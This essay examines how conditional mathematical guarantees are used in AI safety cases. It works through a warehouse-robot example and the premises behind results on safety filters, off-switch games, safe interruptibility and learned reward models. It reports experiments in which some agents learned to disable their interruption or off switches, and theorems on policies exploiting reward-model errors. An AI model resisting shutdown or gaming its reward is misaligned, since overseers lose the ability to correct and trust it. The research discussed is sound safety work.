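# Conditional formal guarantees in AI safety cases: how they are reported and relied on

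## Safety cases, proofs and learned systems

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, and since 2024 AI companies and government researchers have been working out how to write them for AI systems. Most of the evidence comes from tests and inspections, but some can be mathematical. Mathematical evidence usually takes the form of a conditional guarantee, which is a theorem stating that a safety property holds if certain premises hold. The theorem assumes these premises and does not prove them. Modern AI systems learn approximations from data, while the theorems tend to concern exact quantities, so a theorem can be correct and correctly quoted even when its premises are false for the system in use.

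### From reactors to AI models

Most writers borrow their definition of a safety case from the military. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry, which takes its wording from Defence Standard 00-56, defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for a robot in one warehouse therefore doesn't cover the same robot in a hospital corridor. The definition also requires an argument, so a folder of test results becomes a safety case only when someone explains why those results are enough.

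The practice began in the British nuclear industry. According to Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, the industry started writing safety cases for its designs after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and legislation of 1965 made them compulsory. Operators still hold their licences under the 1965 act, and the nuclear regulator, ONR, requires a licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Other industries followed after disasters such as the accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough, which killed 28 people in 1974, and the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 in 1988. The Piper Alpha inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry, and within a decade of their adoption reportable accidents offshore had fallen by more than 75%. This is encouraging, but other changes that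 oil companies made after the disaster may also have contributed. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) favour the method in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, but concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works.

Early safety cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor whose shutdown system relied on computers, and the engineers found no good way to fit software into such a narrative. So they began to require an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals.

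A safety case can also do harm. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, calls "paper safety" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He recalls that it described the aircraft as safe while 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, remained open or poorly mitigated. The engineers at the aircraft's home base had no part in writing it, and few knew that it existed.

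The idea of a safety case reached frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, in 2024. That March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers argue that the probability of catastrophe is below some threshold, for example 0.1%, over a fixed period of deployment. It sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. In October, Buhl and colleagues set out what a safety case would contain: a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The objective in their example sketch is to keep the risk of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million per year. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) records that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research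 body, made safety cases a research agenda in 2024, and that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

AI safety cases remain voluntary in Britain, where the method started. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and lists the absence of safety evidence before release among the gaps. AI companies describe safety cases as something they are still working towards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star".

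### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Suppose a company wants to run a wheeled robot that carries bins along the aisles of a warehouse where people also walk. The top claim of its safety case is that the robot will not injure anyone in this warehouse at its working speed. Nobody can observe that directly, so the company breaks it into subclaims:

1. The sensors detect any person in the robot's path at five metres or more, unless shelving hides that person.
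2. Once the sensors detect someone, the robot stops within two metres.
3. The route planner seldom sends the robot through places where a person may step out from behind the shelving at close range.

Sensor trials can support subclaim 1, and brake tests can support subclaim 2. The argument is the explanation of why the three subclaims together yield the top claim. A robot that detects people at five metres and stops within two has three metres to spare. If someone steps out one metre ahead, the robot cannot stop in time, so only the choice of route protects them. Engineers usually draw the claims, evidence and argument as a diagram, in either Claims-Argument-Evidence or Goal Structuring Notation. Rushby finds the two notations much alike apart from the shapes and the direction of the arrows, and finds both too loose about assumptions.

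A defeater is a reason that, if true, would invalidate a step of the case. Some defeaters concern the evidence. For example, the company tested the brakes on dry concrete, but the loading bay is wet every morning. Others concern the reasoning. All three subclaims could be true, and somebody could still trip over the robot after it has correctly stopped in a dark aisle. Rushby compares defeaters to hazards in a physical system and suggests that reviewers search for them at every step, since people who have built a case tend to look for whatever confirms it.

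Rushby also distinguishes evidential steps from reasoning steps. An evidential step goes from observations to a subclaim, and reviewers have to weigh the evidence and decide whether they can treat the subclaim as settled. A reasoning step goes from subclaims to a higher claim, and Rushby wants it to be deductive, so that anyone who accepts the subclaims must accept the claim. He calls this a radical proposal and does not know whether it will prove feasible. It is attractive because it would confine all the doubt to the evidential steps, where people can look for it.

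Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that safety cases for frontier AI have drifted far from established practice. Their main complaint is that a traditional safety case grows with the system from the first design to decommissioning, whereas the AI versions mostly justify a finished model at release. They say an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the case for its safety. They also find claims that rest on evidence with no argument connecting the two, including one published template's claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattack. If AI developers carry over none of the methods that worked in aviation and nuclear power, the success of those methods gives them no reason to adopt the name "safety case". Feakins and colleagues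 concede that the field is new, that its evaluation methods show "significant rigour", and that the work has been "immensely influential" and useful for thinking about deployment risks. Their complaint about timing already looks weaker, because OpenAI's guidelines ask for structured safety documentation before a company continues a frontier training run. For theorems, the complaint about missing arguments matters more than the one about timing.

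### Where a theorem enters

Tests only weakly support subclaim 3, about the route planner, because close encounters are rare and a month without one may be luck. A theorem about the planner seems to offer far better support, and the company will be tempted to attach it to subclaim 3 as one more item of evidence, next to the brake tests.

But a conditional guarantee establishes only that subclaim 3 holds if the guarantee's premises hold. In Rushby's terms that is a reasoning step, and an excellent one, but each premise still needs an evidential step to support it. He illustrates this with a syllogism: all men are mortal, Spiderman is a man, so Spiderman is mortal. A proof checker will accept it because the conclusion follows from the premises. Only a person who knows something about Spiderman can object. A safety case that only lists the theorem as evidence has the fault that Feakins and colleagues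 describe, a claim with no argument to support it, and it doesn't show the reader the premises.

They also doubt that formal methods, the mathematical verification of software, will work for general-purpose neural networks, because engineers have long questioned whether these methods are practical even for much smaller programs. Cheaper and faster proofs would partly answer that doubt, but they would not help the company find out whether the premises are true in its warehouse.

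### The robot as a Markov decision process

To see what such premises look like, we need the mathematical model behind most theorems about learned decision-making, the Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- States. A state describes everything that bears on what happens next: the robot's square on the warehouse floor, the direction it faces, the squares where people stand.
- Actions. The robot can move forward, turn left, turn right or wait.
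- Transition probabilities. For each state *s* and action *a*, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the next state is *s*′. People move unpredictably, so these are seldom 0 or 1.
- Rewards. Let a delivery earn 10 points and a collision cost 100. Either one ends the run, and everything else scores 0.
- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one move later is worth nine tenths as much.

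A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A value function gives, for each state, the total discounted reward that the robot can expect if it follows a given policy from there on. It is often handier to give a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) to each action in each state, on the supposition that the robot acts as well as possible afterwards. These best values satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

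*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward, the sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum is taken over the actions available in each next state. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best actions that can follow.

A robot has two routes to the packing station. The short route takes two moves, and on the first there is a 2% chance that a person steps out and the robot hits them. The value of this route is 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.82. On the long route, the robot makes four moves and meets nobody, so the value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A robot that picks the route with the higher value takes the long one.

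We can prove a small conditional guarantee from this model. Suppose the penalty for a collision is *C* points instead of 100, waiting is always possible, and a waiting robot never collides with anyone. The best policy is worth at least 0, because the robot could wait for ever, and at most 10 − *Cp*, where *p* is the probability of a collision, discounted like everything else. So *p* is at most 10/*C*, which is one in a million if the penalty is ten million points.

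The proof is sound, and it needs the following:

1. The transition probabilities in the model are those of the real warehouse.
2. A waiting robot never collides with anyone.
3. The robot follows the best policy exactly.

Even the property it provides is a little weaker than it sounds. With γ = 0.9, a collision on the 23rd move counts only about a tenth as much as one on the first, so the bound on *p* is loose for collisions late in a run.

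### A table and a network

Premise 3 can be met in the tabular setting, where there are few enough states and actions to store a separate value for each pair. A floor of 600 squares and four directions gives 2,400 states, and adding one person who may stand on any square raises that to 1.44 million. With four actions, the table has under six million entries, which an ordinary laptop can hold. The company can fill it by starting every entry at 0 and repeatedly applying Bellman's equation to all of them. Each sweep shrinks the largest remaining error by at least a tenth, so after a hundred sweeps the error is less than a thirty-thousandth of its original size, which is accurate enough for practical purposes.

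With three people in the warehouse, the same count gives more than 500 billion states. If the robot has a camera instead of a map, the number of possible images has nearly ten thousand digits, even at 64 by 64 grey pixels with 256 shades each. Nobody can store a table with an entry for each image, let alone sweep through it.

So the company uses function approximation, replacing the table with a fitted function, usually a neural network, that takes the camera image and returns a value for each action. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs roughly satisfy Bellman's equation in the situations the robot has met. The network generalises, returning sensible values for many images that never occurred in training. But it also introduces errors, which are awkward to correct because the same parameters serve every state. A correction for one aisle can shift the values for another,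 whereas correcting one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged.

Small errors in the network's estimates can change the robot's route. If the network overrates the short route by a quarter of a point and underrates the long one by as much, it returns 7.07 for the short route and 7.04 for the long one, and the robot now drives past the place where people step out. A larger penalty for collisions would widen the gap between these two routes. But the network would then have to fit values from 10 down to minus ten million, and an error that is tiny on that scale can exceed the difference in value between a route with a slight risk and a route with none.

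The theorem covers a robot that takes its actions from the exact table, but the robot in the aisle runs the network. In its safety case, the company could leave the theorem out and rest subclaim 3 on tests, which were already too weak. It could cite the theorem only as the reason for choosing this design. Or it could add a subclaim that the network's values are close enough to the exact ones in every state the robot will meet. It would then have to define "close enough" and find a way to measure the network's distance from a table that nobody can compute.

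## What a guarantee with premises says

The company's theorem about its robot has the form "if A, then G", where A is all the premises together and G is the safety property. If A is false, the theorem doesn't imply that G is true or that it is false. Suppose someone proves that the robot stops within two metres on a dry floor. The proof doesn't cover wet floors, where the robot may still stop within two metres because its tyres are new, or may slide for five.

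*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than a hundred participants, says that formal verification provides "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". The 100% covers only the step from the assumptions to the conclusion. The paper also says that the methods of the time could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

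### Premises that are nearly true

Engineers encounter nearly true premises more often than plainly false ones. But "A is nearly true" also implies nothing about G until someone proves a further theorem relating how far A is from holding to how far G can fall short.

The collision bound for the warehouse robot is an example of such a theorem. It rests on the assumption that a waiting robot never collides with anyone. Suppose instead that people occasionally walk into a waiting robot, and let *q* be the probability of this, discounted in the same way as *p*. Waiting forever is now worth at least −*qC* instead of 0. The best policy is therefore worth at least −*qC*, and still at most 10 − *Cp*, so *p* is at most 10/*C* + *q*. The bound rises by only *q*, but if *q* is one in a thousand, it goes from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

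With other premises, a single exception can defeat the guarantee. Many theorems about learning assume that the robot can get from any state to any other, so that it can try everything and recover from its mistakes. This might be true everywhere in the warehouse except the foot of the loading dock, from which the robot cannot climb back. A learner that keeps trying every action in every state will then eventually drive off the dock, with probability 1.

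Researchers cannot avoid this difficulty by proving a theorem with no premises. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. A learner with no prior knowledge cannot tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that even with a human mentor, an algorithm in general either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. The guarantee returns if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that the algorithm could learn in a setting without catastrophes. So researchers can replace one premise with another that is easier to satisfy.

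### Kinds of premise

Some theorems assume a perfect component. In 2026 Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, studied safety filters, which check each action that a learning agent proposes and override the dangerous ones. They start from the largest set of states in which the agent can stay clear of failure for ever. For the warehouse robot, this would include every position and speed from which it can still brake in time. A perfect filter replaces any action that might lead out of the set and leaves every other action alone. The theorem also needs training to start inside the set, rewards to have a limit and the dynamics never to change. It then has three parts:

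- The agent never leaves the safe set, even during training.
- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes with bounded rewards also converges when the filter is in place.
- If the learned policy comes within ε of the best value obtainable with the filter, then the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy.

The first part follows almost immediately from the definition of a perfect filter. The third is more surprising, because researchers had widely believed that filtering reduces performance. Because of the ε, the theorem still holds in weaker form when training is imperfect. The theorem has no corresponding term for an imperfect filter, and perfect filters are hard to obtain. The exact method for computing one does not scale beyond six continuous dimensions, and the simulated car in the experiments had more than forty.

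Oh and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to approximate the filter. One version used a learned estimate of which states were safe. It allowed some violations, but fewer than two standard methods without a filter. Another version simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and permitted the action only if the car ended up in a state known to be safe. It had no violations in five runs on each of two tasks. This version could work because a stationary car is safe in this benchmark and the simulation was accurate. The warehouse company would have to establish both premises for its own robot, which may not be safe when stationary because people can walk into it. The dispute over world models arises from premises like these, about the environment and how well anyone knows it.

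Researchers can sometimes weaken a premise like this. Shields, which are closely related to safety filters, traditionally assume that the agent sees the current state, but real sensor readings arrive late. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to handle delayed observations and tests them in a driving simulator.

The premise that there are finitely many states is easier to overlook. Two earlier guarantees for agents that ask for help rely on this premise, which lets the agent ask about every state if it runs long enough. Plaut and colleagues object that a real agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice. Their own theorem allows infinitely many states, but it requires a measure of similarity between states and assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones.

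Guarantees can assume exactness in several ways. The collision bound requires the robot to follow the best policy exactly. Theorems about several learners often assume an equilibrium, in which no learner could gain by changing only its own policy. Even with one learner, the balance point that a theorem refers to may not exist. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that one algorithm converges if its equations have a solution, and gives an example in which they have none. Most proofs also use exact real numbers, which computers round.

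Many guarantees also have premises about people. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide whether to switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Asking is worth 6 if the human always decides correctly, so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch enabled. If the human errs a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth 6 − 10*e*, and the incentive remains as long as *e* is below 0.4. If the robot is instead certain that the action is worth 10, asking is worth 10(1 − *e*), and any error removes the incentive. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the general rule that a robot certain of the action's value has an incentive to ask only if the human is rational, meaning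 that they always choose the better option.

Finally, a theorem's formal terms have to mean what readers take them to mean. Some theorems guarantee "asymptotic optimality", which compares the agent with the best policy from wherever the agent has ended up. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell meets this standard, since all its actions are equally good.

### Safely interruptible agents

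*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how an operator could repeatedly press a robot's red button without teaching the robot to avoid it. In one example, with a discount factor of 0.5, the robot can stay in a quiet area, where each step earns 0.9, or also use a busy area, where each step earns 1. Without interruptions, the busy plan is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 and the quiet one 1.8. If an operator interrupts the robot in the busy area at least half the time and makes it take an action that earns nothing, the value of the busy plan falls below 1.75. A robot that counts interruptions as part of its environment will then stay in the quiet area, where no interruptions happen.

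Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own policy, imposed from outside. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, what it learns approaches the policy that would be best with no further interruptions.

They then compare two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), and after each move both shift the entry for that state and action towards a target:

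- Q-learning's target is *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), which uses the best action available in the next state.
- Sarsa's target is *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action that the robot actually takes next.

When the operator overrides the next action, Sarsa uses the override in its target, so the values in its table come to reflect the interruptions. Q-learning's target does not depend on the robot's next action. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, using the two areas as the counterexample. A small change fixes Sarsa by drawing the *a*′ in the target from the robot's own policy instead of using the override.

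The result for Q-learning needs all of the following:

1. There are finitely many states, and the robot can get from any of them to any other.
2. Rewards stay within fixed limits.
3. The learning rates for each entry shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite and quickly enough that the sum of their squares is finite.
4. The robot tries every action in every state infinitely often, while its random exploratory moves die out.
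5. The button's probability of working starts below 1 and rises to 1 in the limit.

The button must sometimes fail, which is a surprising condition for a safety theorem. If it always worked in some state, the robot might never learn what its own choices there lead to. One schedule in the paper makes the button work with probability 1 − 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit to a state, so on the hundredth visit the robot still has a one-in-ten chance of ignoring a press. A designer can make the button more reliable, but the robot then explores more slowly. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up for groups of agents, shortens the list of conditions to "under conditions on exploration".

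The guarantee also assumes a tabular setting, which the paper does not list among its labelled assumptions because it is part of the algorithms' definition. Using a deep network violates this premise, and usually the premise of infinite visits as well, since a robot with a camera rarely records the same image twice.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested what happens when the theorem's premises are false. Their agent had to pass through a corridor where it had a 50% chance of being interrupted for the rest of the episode, and it could take a detour to a button that disabled the interruptions. Rainbow, a deep-learning descendant of Q-learning, used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units instead of a table. It trained for a million steps, not the infinite visits the theorem assumes, and 1% of its moves were still random at the end. Rainbow still ignored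 the interruptions, as the theorem predicts for a table. A2C, which learns from the actions its own policy takes, learned to press the disabling button. This is decent evidence for the design, although Leike and colleagues left out the worst-performing quarter of the runs and the task was tiny. The evidence comes from the experiment, for which the theorem supplied the hypothesis.

Langlois and Everitt later extended the proof to every kind of override, still assuming a table and infinite visits. Whether an algorithm ignores overrides depends on the equation it solves in the limit. The usual explanation, from Leike and colleagues, was that it depends on whether the algorithm learns from its own policy or can learn about a different one, but Langlois and Everitt showed that a version of Sarsa that learns from its own policy ignores overrides too. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether policy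 search, which adjusts a policy directly to collect more reward, could easily be made safe in their sense. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, a policy-search method learned to disable the off switch.

Another test grid had a bottle of whisky on the route, which gave a small reward and then made many of the agent's later moves random. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky because it ignored the random moves, just as it ignored overrides. The policy-search agent avoided it. An agent that is safely interruptible in the formal sense can therefore be indifferent to damage to itself, which few readers would guess from the word "safely".

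### Guarantees that are easily confused

Orseau and Armstrong's theorems are all asymptotic. They describe the limit of endless learning, but not how many steps the robot needs to get close to that limit. Langlois and Everitt trained their agents for 100 million steps on small grids. A warehouse robot making one decision per second would need more than three years to take that many steps.

A finite-sample guarantee, by contrast, bounds the error after a stated number of steps. Plaut and colleagues prove one for the total reward their agent loses compared with its mentor over *T* steps. If the states vary along *n* dimensions, the bound grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), so the bound on the average loss per step shrinks slowly. Cutting it to a tenth takes a million times as many steps with two dimensions, and 10²² times as many with ten. The agent may do much better than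 this, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

A guarantee about average behavior can be mistaken for a worst-case guarantee. Much research on safe reinforcement learning limits the expected harm from failures, and Oh and colleagues object that this permits rare catastrophes. A limit of one expected collision per thousand runs allows a fleet that makes a thousand runs a day to average one collision a day. Their own theorem rules out every violation, provided the filter is perfect. In the workshop report *Science of Safe AI*, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) write that probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems, but depend on assumptions about the distribution of inputs and can miss rare events. They write that worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain and need assumptions about the environment, and that designers who exaggerate the worst case may build a system so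 cautious that it becomes less safe.

Averages over time can mislead in the same way. Orseau and Armstrong define a weak form of safe interruptibility, in which only the average shortfall has to approach zero. A robot that misbehaves at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on for ever can satisfy it. They prove only this weak form for their most ambitious case, an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

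Proving that a safe policy exists also doesn't prove that training finds it. Orseau and Armstrong show in a single line that the optimal policy is safely interruptible, but they need the whole list of premises to show that Q-learning reaches that policy. A developer therefore can't conclude anything from the one-line result about the policy that training produced.

The last confusion is between a design and the program that runs. The Q-learning theorem covers updates to the entry for the action the robot actually took. In the off-switch test, an interruption could turn a proposed move left into a move up. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the move up, and they report that this was important for the result. A reviewer who had checked the mathematics but not that part of the code would have approved the original program, which the theorem didn't describe.

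### False, untested and harmless premises

Alur and colleagues call on developers to state their assumptions explicitly, because systems can fail when those assumptions do not hold in practice. Listing them is a good start, but different assumptions can need very different treatment.

Recoverability, the premise that the robot can recover from any mistake, is false but can look true in a simulator. Each simulated episode ends with a reset, so tests there will confirm the premise every time. On the warehouse floor, it fails for exactly the accidents the safety case is about, because a robot that has crushed someone's foot cannot undo the injury by driving well afterwards.

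The perfect filter is a harder case because it must never permit an unsafe action and never block a safe one. For the version that simulated an emergency manoeuvre, Oh and colleagues have an argument that it meets the first condition, and they recorded no violations. The second condition is untested, because checking it would require the largest safe set, which no one can compute exactly for a system with forty dimensions. The filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones, which is indirect evidence that the filter blocks little of value. A company that only wants to claim "no collisions" can leave the second condition untested, but it needs both conditions if it also claims that the filter does not reduce performance.

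A premise can also be false without undermining the result. To prove their results for Q-learning and Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the decision to interrupt depends only on the robot's current state. Real operators also respond to what happened earlier, such as three mistakes in a row. But they explain in a footnote that the condition mainly simplifies the proofs and that most of the results do not need it, since a history of mistakes affects when the robot is overridden but does not change the environment. Anyone relying on one of the results still has to check that it holds without the condition. For their idealised agent, Orseau and Armstrong also make the simplifying assumption that its policy stays fixed between bouts of exploration, and write that they "expect" this to be unnecessary. That is a plausible conjecture from the people best placed to judge, but until someone proves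 the theorem without the assumption, a safety case that uses the theorem has to show that the assumption holds.

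## What happens to a theorem when exact quantities are learned

Before the warehouse company can rely on its network, it needs a theorem that bounds how much the network's errors can weaken the guarantee. Some guarantees have such a theorem with a useful bound. Others have a bound so large that it excludes nothing, and some no longer hold once a fitted function replaces the table.

Most of these theorems use the worst-case error, the largest gap between the learned and the true quantity over all inputs. Engineers who train a network usually report its average error, the gap averaged over some distribution of inputs. The worst-case error can be very large even when the average error is tiny.

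### A usable error term

In 1994 Singh and Yee studied an agent that has an estimated value for every state and knows the transition probabilities. The agent acts greedily, which means it looks one move ahead and takes the action with the highest immediate reward plus estimated value discounted by γ. They proved that if no estimate is wrong by more than *e*, the agent loses at most 2γ*e*/(1 − γ) compared with the best policy.

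In the proof, the estimates concern the next state, so comparing two actions means multiplying their estimates by γ. One action may look better than it is by γ*e* and the other worse by γ*e*, so a single wrong choice loses at most 2γ*e*. In the worst case the agent loses this much at every step, and the discounted total is 2γ*e*(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γ*e*/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible discounted total is 100. A worst-case error of 0.1 then lowers the agent's total by at most 19.8, and an error of 0.01 lowers it by less than 2. A loss of 19.8 is large, but the bound still rules out most bad policies.

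The company's network returns a value for each action instead of each state, so the error is not discounted at the first step and the bound becomes 2*e*/(1 − γ). The quarter-point errors led the robot to take the short route, which lost it 0.47 points. With γ = 0.9 the bound is 5 points, because it allows for an equally bad choice at every step.

The company cares about collisions, so it also has to account for the error in its own theorem. If the robot's policy falls short of the best one by at most *d* points, its value is at least −*d* and still at most 10 − *Cp*, so the collision probability *p* is at most (10 + *d*)/*C*, where *d* is 20*e*. With a penalty *C* of ten million, an error of half a point only raises the bound from one in a million to two in a million, but half a point is one twenty-millionth of the penalty. A network accurate to a thousandth of the penalty has an error of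 10,000 points, which raises the bound to about 2%.

A larger penalty does not solve this. If the error is a fraction *r* of the penalty, the bound is 10/*C* + 20*r*, which stays above 20*r* however large *C* becomes. Under the exact theorem, the company could make the bound as small as it liked by raising the penalty, but with a learned value function, the network's accuracy limits how small the bound can get.

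### A vacuous error term

Singh and Yee's bound applies to estimates that are already close to the best possible values. One way to look for those values is approximate policy iteration, in which the agent estimates the values of its current policy, switches to the policy that is greedy on those estimates, and repeats. With exact values and finitely many states and actions, this ends at the best policy. If the estimates can be off by up to *e* in each round, the standard bound on the eventual loss, given in Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's textbook, is 2γ*e*/(1 − γ)².

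The second factor of 1 − γ comes from the repetition. Each round keeps a fraction γ of the previous shortfall and can add another 2γ*e*/(1 − γ), and these additions accumulate. With the same numbers as before, the bound on the loss is 1,980, although the loss cannot exceed 100. The bound is vacuous because every policy satisfies it, including one that always takes the worst action.

If the bound is vacuous, the company still has only its tests to go on, as it did before the theorem, though a vacuous bound isn't evidence that the robot drives badly. The bound rules something out only when the worst-case error is below about 0.005, on values that run up to 100. Both bounds are proportional to the error, so "graceful degradation" would accurately describe either one, and readers would have to put in the numbers to find out which one helps them.

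### A guarantee that fails

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy devised an example in which the theorem itself no longer holds when the values are learned. The example has two states, A and B. The agent moves to B from either state, and every reward is zero, so both states have a true value of zero. The approximation has one adjustable weight, *w*, and gives A the value *w* and B the value 2*w*. Setting *w* to zero represents the true values exactly.

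Now apply Bellman's equation in sweeps, as the company did with its table. The next state is always B, so the new target for both states is 2γ*w*. Unless the target is zero, no weight can give A and B the same value, so the fit has to compromise. Least squares picks the new weight *w*′ that minimises

(*w*′ − 2γ*w*)² + (2*w*′ − 2γ*w*)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5*w*′ = 6γ*w*, so every sweep multiplies the weight by 6γ/5. If γ is above 5/6, the weight grows without limit unless it starts at exactly zero. With γ = 0.9, a hundred sweeps turn a weight of 0.01 into about 22. If the values were stored in a table instead, the same hundred sweeps would remove almost all of the error.

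The Bellman step reduces the worst-case error from 2*w* to 2γ*w*, but the fit, which minimises the average squared error, then raises the error at B to 2.4γ*w*. The theorem about tables depends on the worst-case error shrinking in every sweep, and a fitting method that minimises an average can undo that reduction.

The result also depends on how the fit weights each state. Least squares gave A and B equal weight, although an agent in this environment leaves A after one move and never returns. If only B had weight, each sweep would multiply *w* by γ and the values would converge. With γ = 0.9, the values diverge when A has more than a third of the weight.

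This approximation is realizable, which means that its family of functions includes the true values. It lacks Bellman completeness, which requires that applying Bellman's equation to any function in the family yields another function in the family. The blog post *An Incomplete Theory for RL* calls completeness "a strange assumption", though many algorithms for learning values rely on it, and adds that it may not hold even approximately in practice. Using a larger network can make a complete family incomplete, although engineers tend to assume that a larger network can only help. In the two-state example, the family that contains only *w* = 0 is complete, and adding any other single weight makes it incomplete.

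Nobody has shown that completeness is always necessary. Researchers have proved that realizability and good coverage of the states are not enough for learning from a fixed set of data, but *An Incomplete Theory for RL* lists the question as open for agents that collect their own data. Divergence is also far from certain in practice. Rainbow, the deep-learning agent that ignored interruptions in the grid test, learned a workable policy with a network. But the company can't cite the convergence theorem for tables to show that its own network will converge.

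### Average error and policies that look for mistakes

Suppose a network correctly values all but ten of a million situations and overrates those ten by 100 points each. Its average error is a thousandth of a point, and its worst-case error is 100. Random sampling would rarely find the errors, but a policy that takes the highest-valued action will lead to one of the ten situations whenever it can reach one.

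The average error depends on which situations are in the data, and the policy changes which situations occur. Theorists measure this change with the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state and how often the data contain it. If the robot spends a tenth of its time in a state that appears in one of every 100,000 training examples, the coefficient is at least 10,000. The average error along the robot's path can then be 10,000 times the average the engineers measured.

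In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences for reward learning, in which a reward model learns from data what people want and a policy then learns to collect as much of the predicted reward as it can. They measure the policy by its regret, which runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution counts as safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on it leads to a policy with regret below some limit *L*.

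Their first theorem shows that if the data give every combination of state and action some probability, a small enough ε always makes the distribution safe. But the ε they can guarantee to be small enough is proportional to the probability of the rarest combination. The company's table for one robot and one person had 5.76 million entries. With data spread evenly over all of them and a regret limit of 0.1, the average error must be below about one eighty-millionth of the range of rewards, even in the most favourable case. They also show that their condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

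If the developer fixes ε in advance, the results turn negative. A bad policy may stay within a region that holds less than ε of the data. A reward model can then be right everywhere else and greatly overrate that region without exceeding the permitted average error, which makes the bad policy look best. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose reward model learns to penalise harmful answers. Harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space will be very rare in the data, so the model may reward them with almost no loss of accuracy. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with separate regions (a hundred when ε = 0.01), no data distribution is safe, because at least one region must hold too little of the data.

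Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences. The usual remedy there is to penalise a policy for moving too far from the model it started as. Fluri and colleagues prove that this penalty doesn't remove the problem. The data remain unsafe if, for every prompt, there is some bad answer that the starting model gives rarely enough. A well-behaved starting model easily meets this condition, since it seldom produces the bad answers that the reward model would have to learn from.

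These theorems show what could go wrong, but Fluri and colleagues treat training as a black box and don't estimate how likely it is to produce the bad reward model. They call their results "weak evidence" that current alignment methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use. They also assume that the policy is exactly optimal for the learned reward or, in the penalised case, for the reward minus the penalty. A weaker optimiser might never find the mistake. They derive an exact test for whether a distribution is safe when training has no such penalty, but it requires the true reward function, and a developer who had that would not need a reward model.

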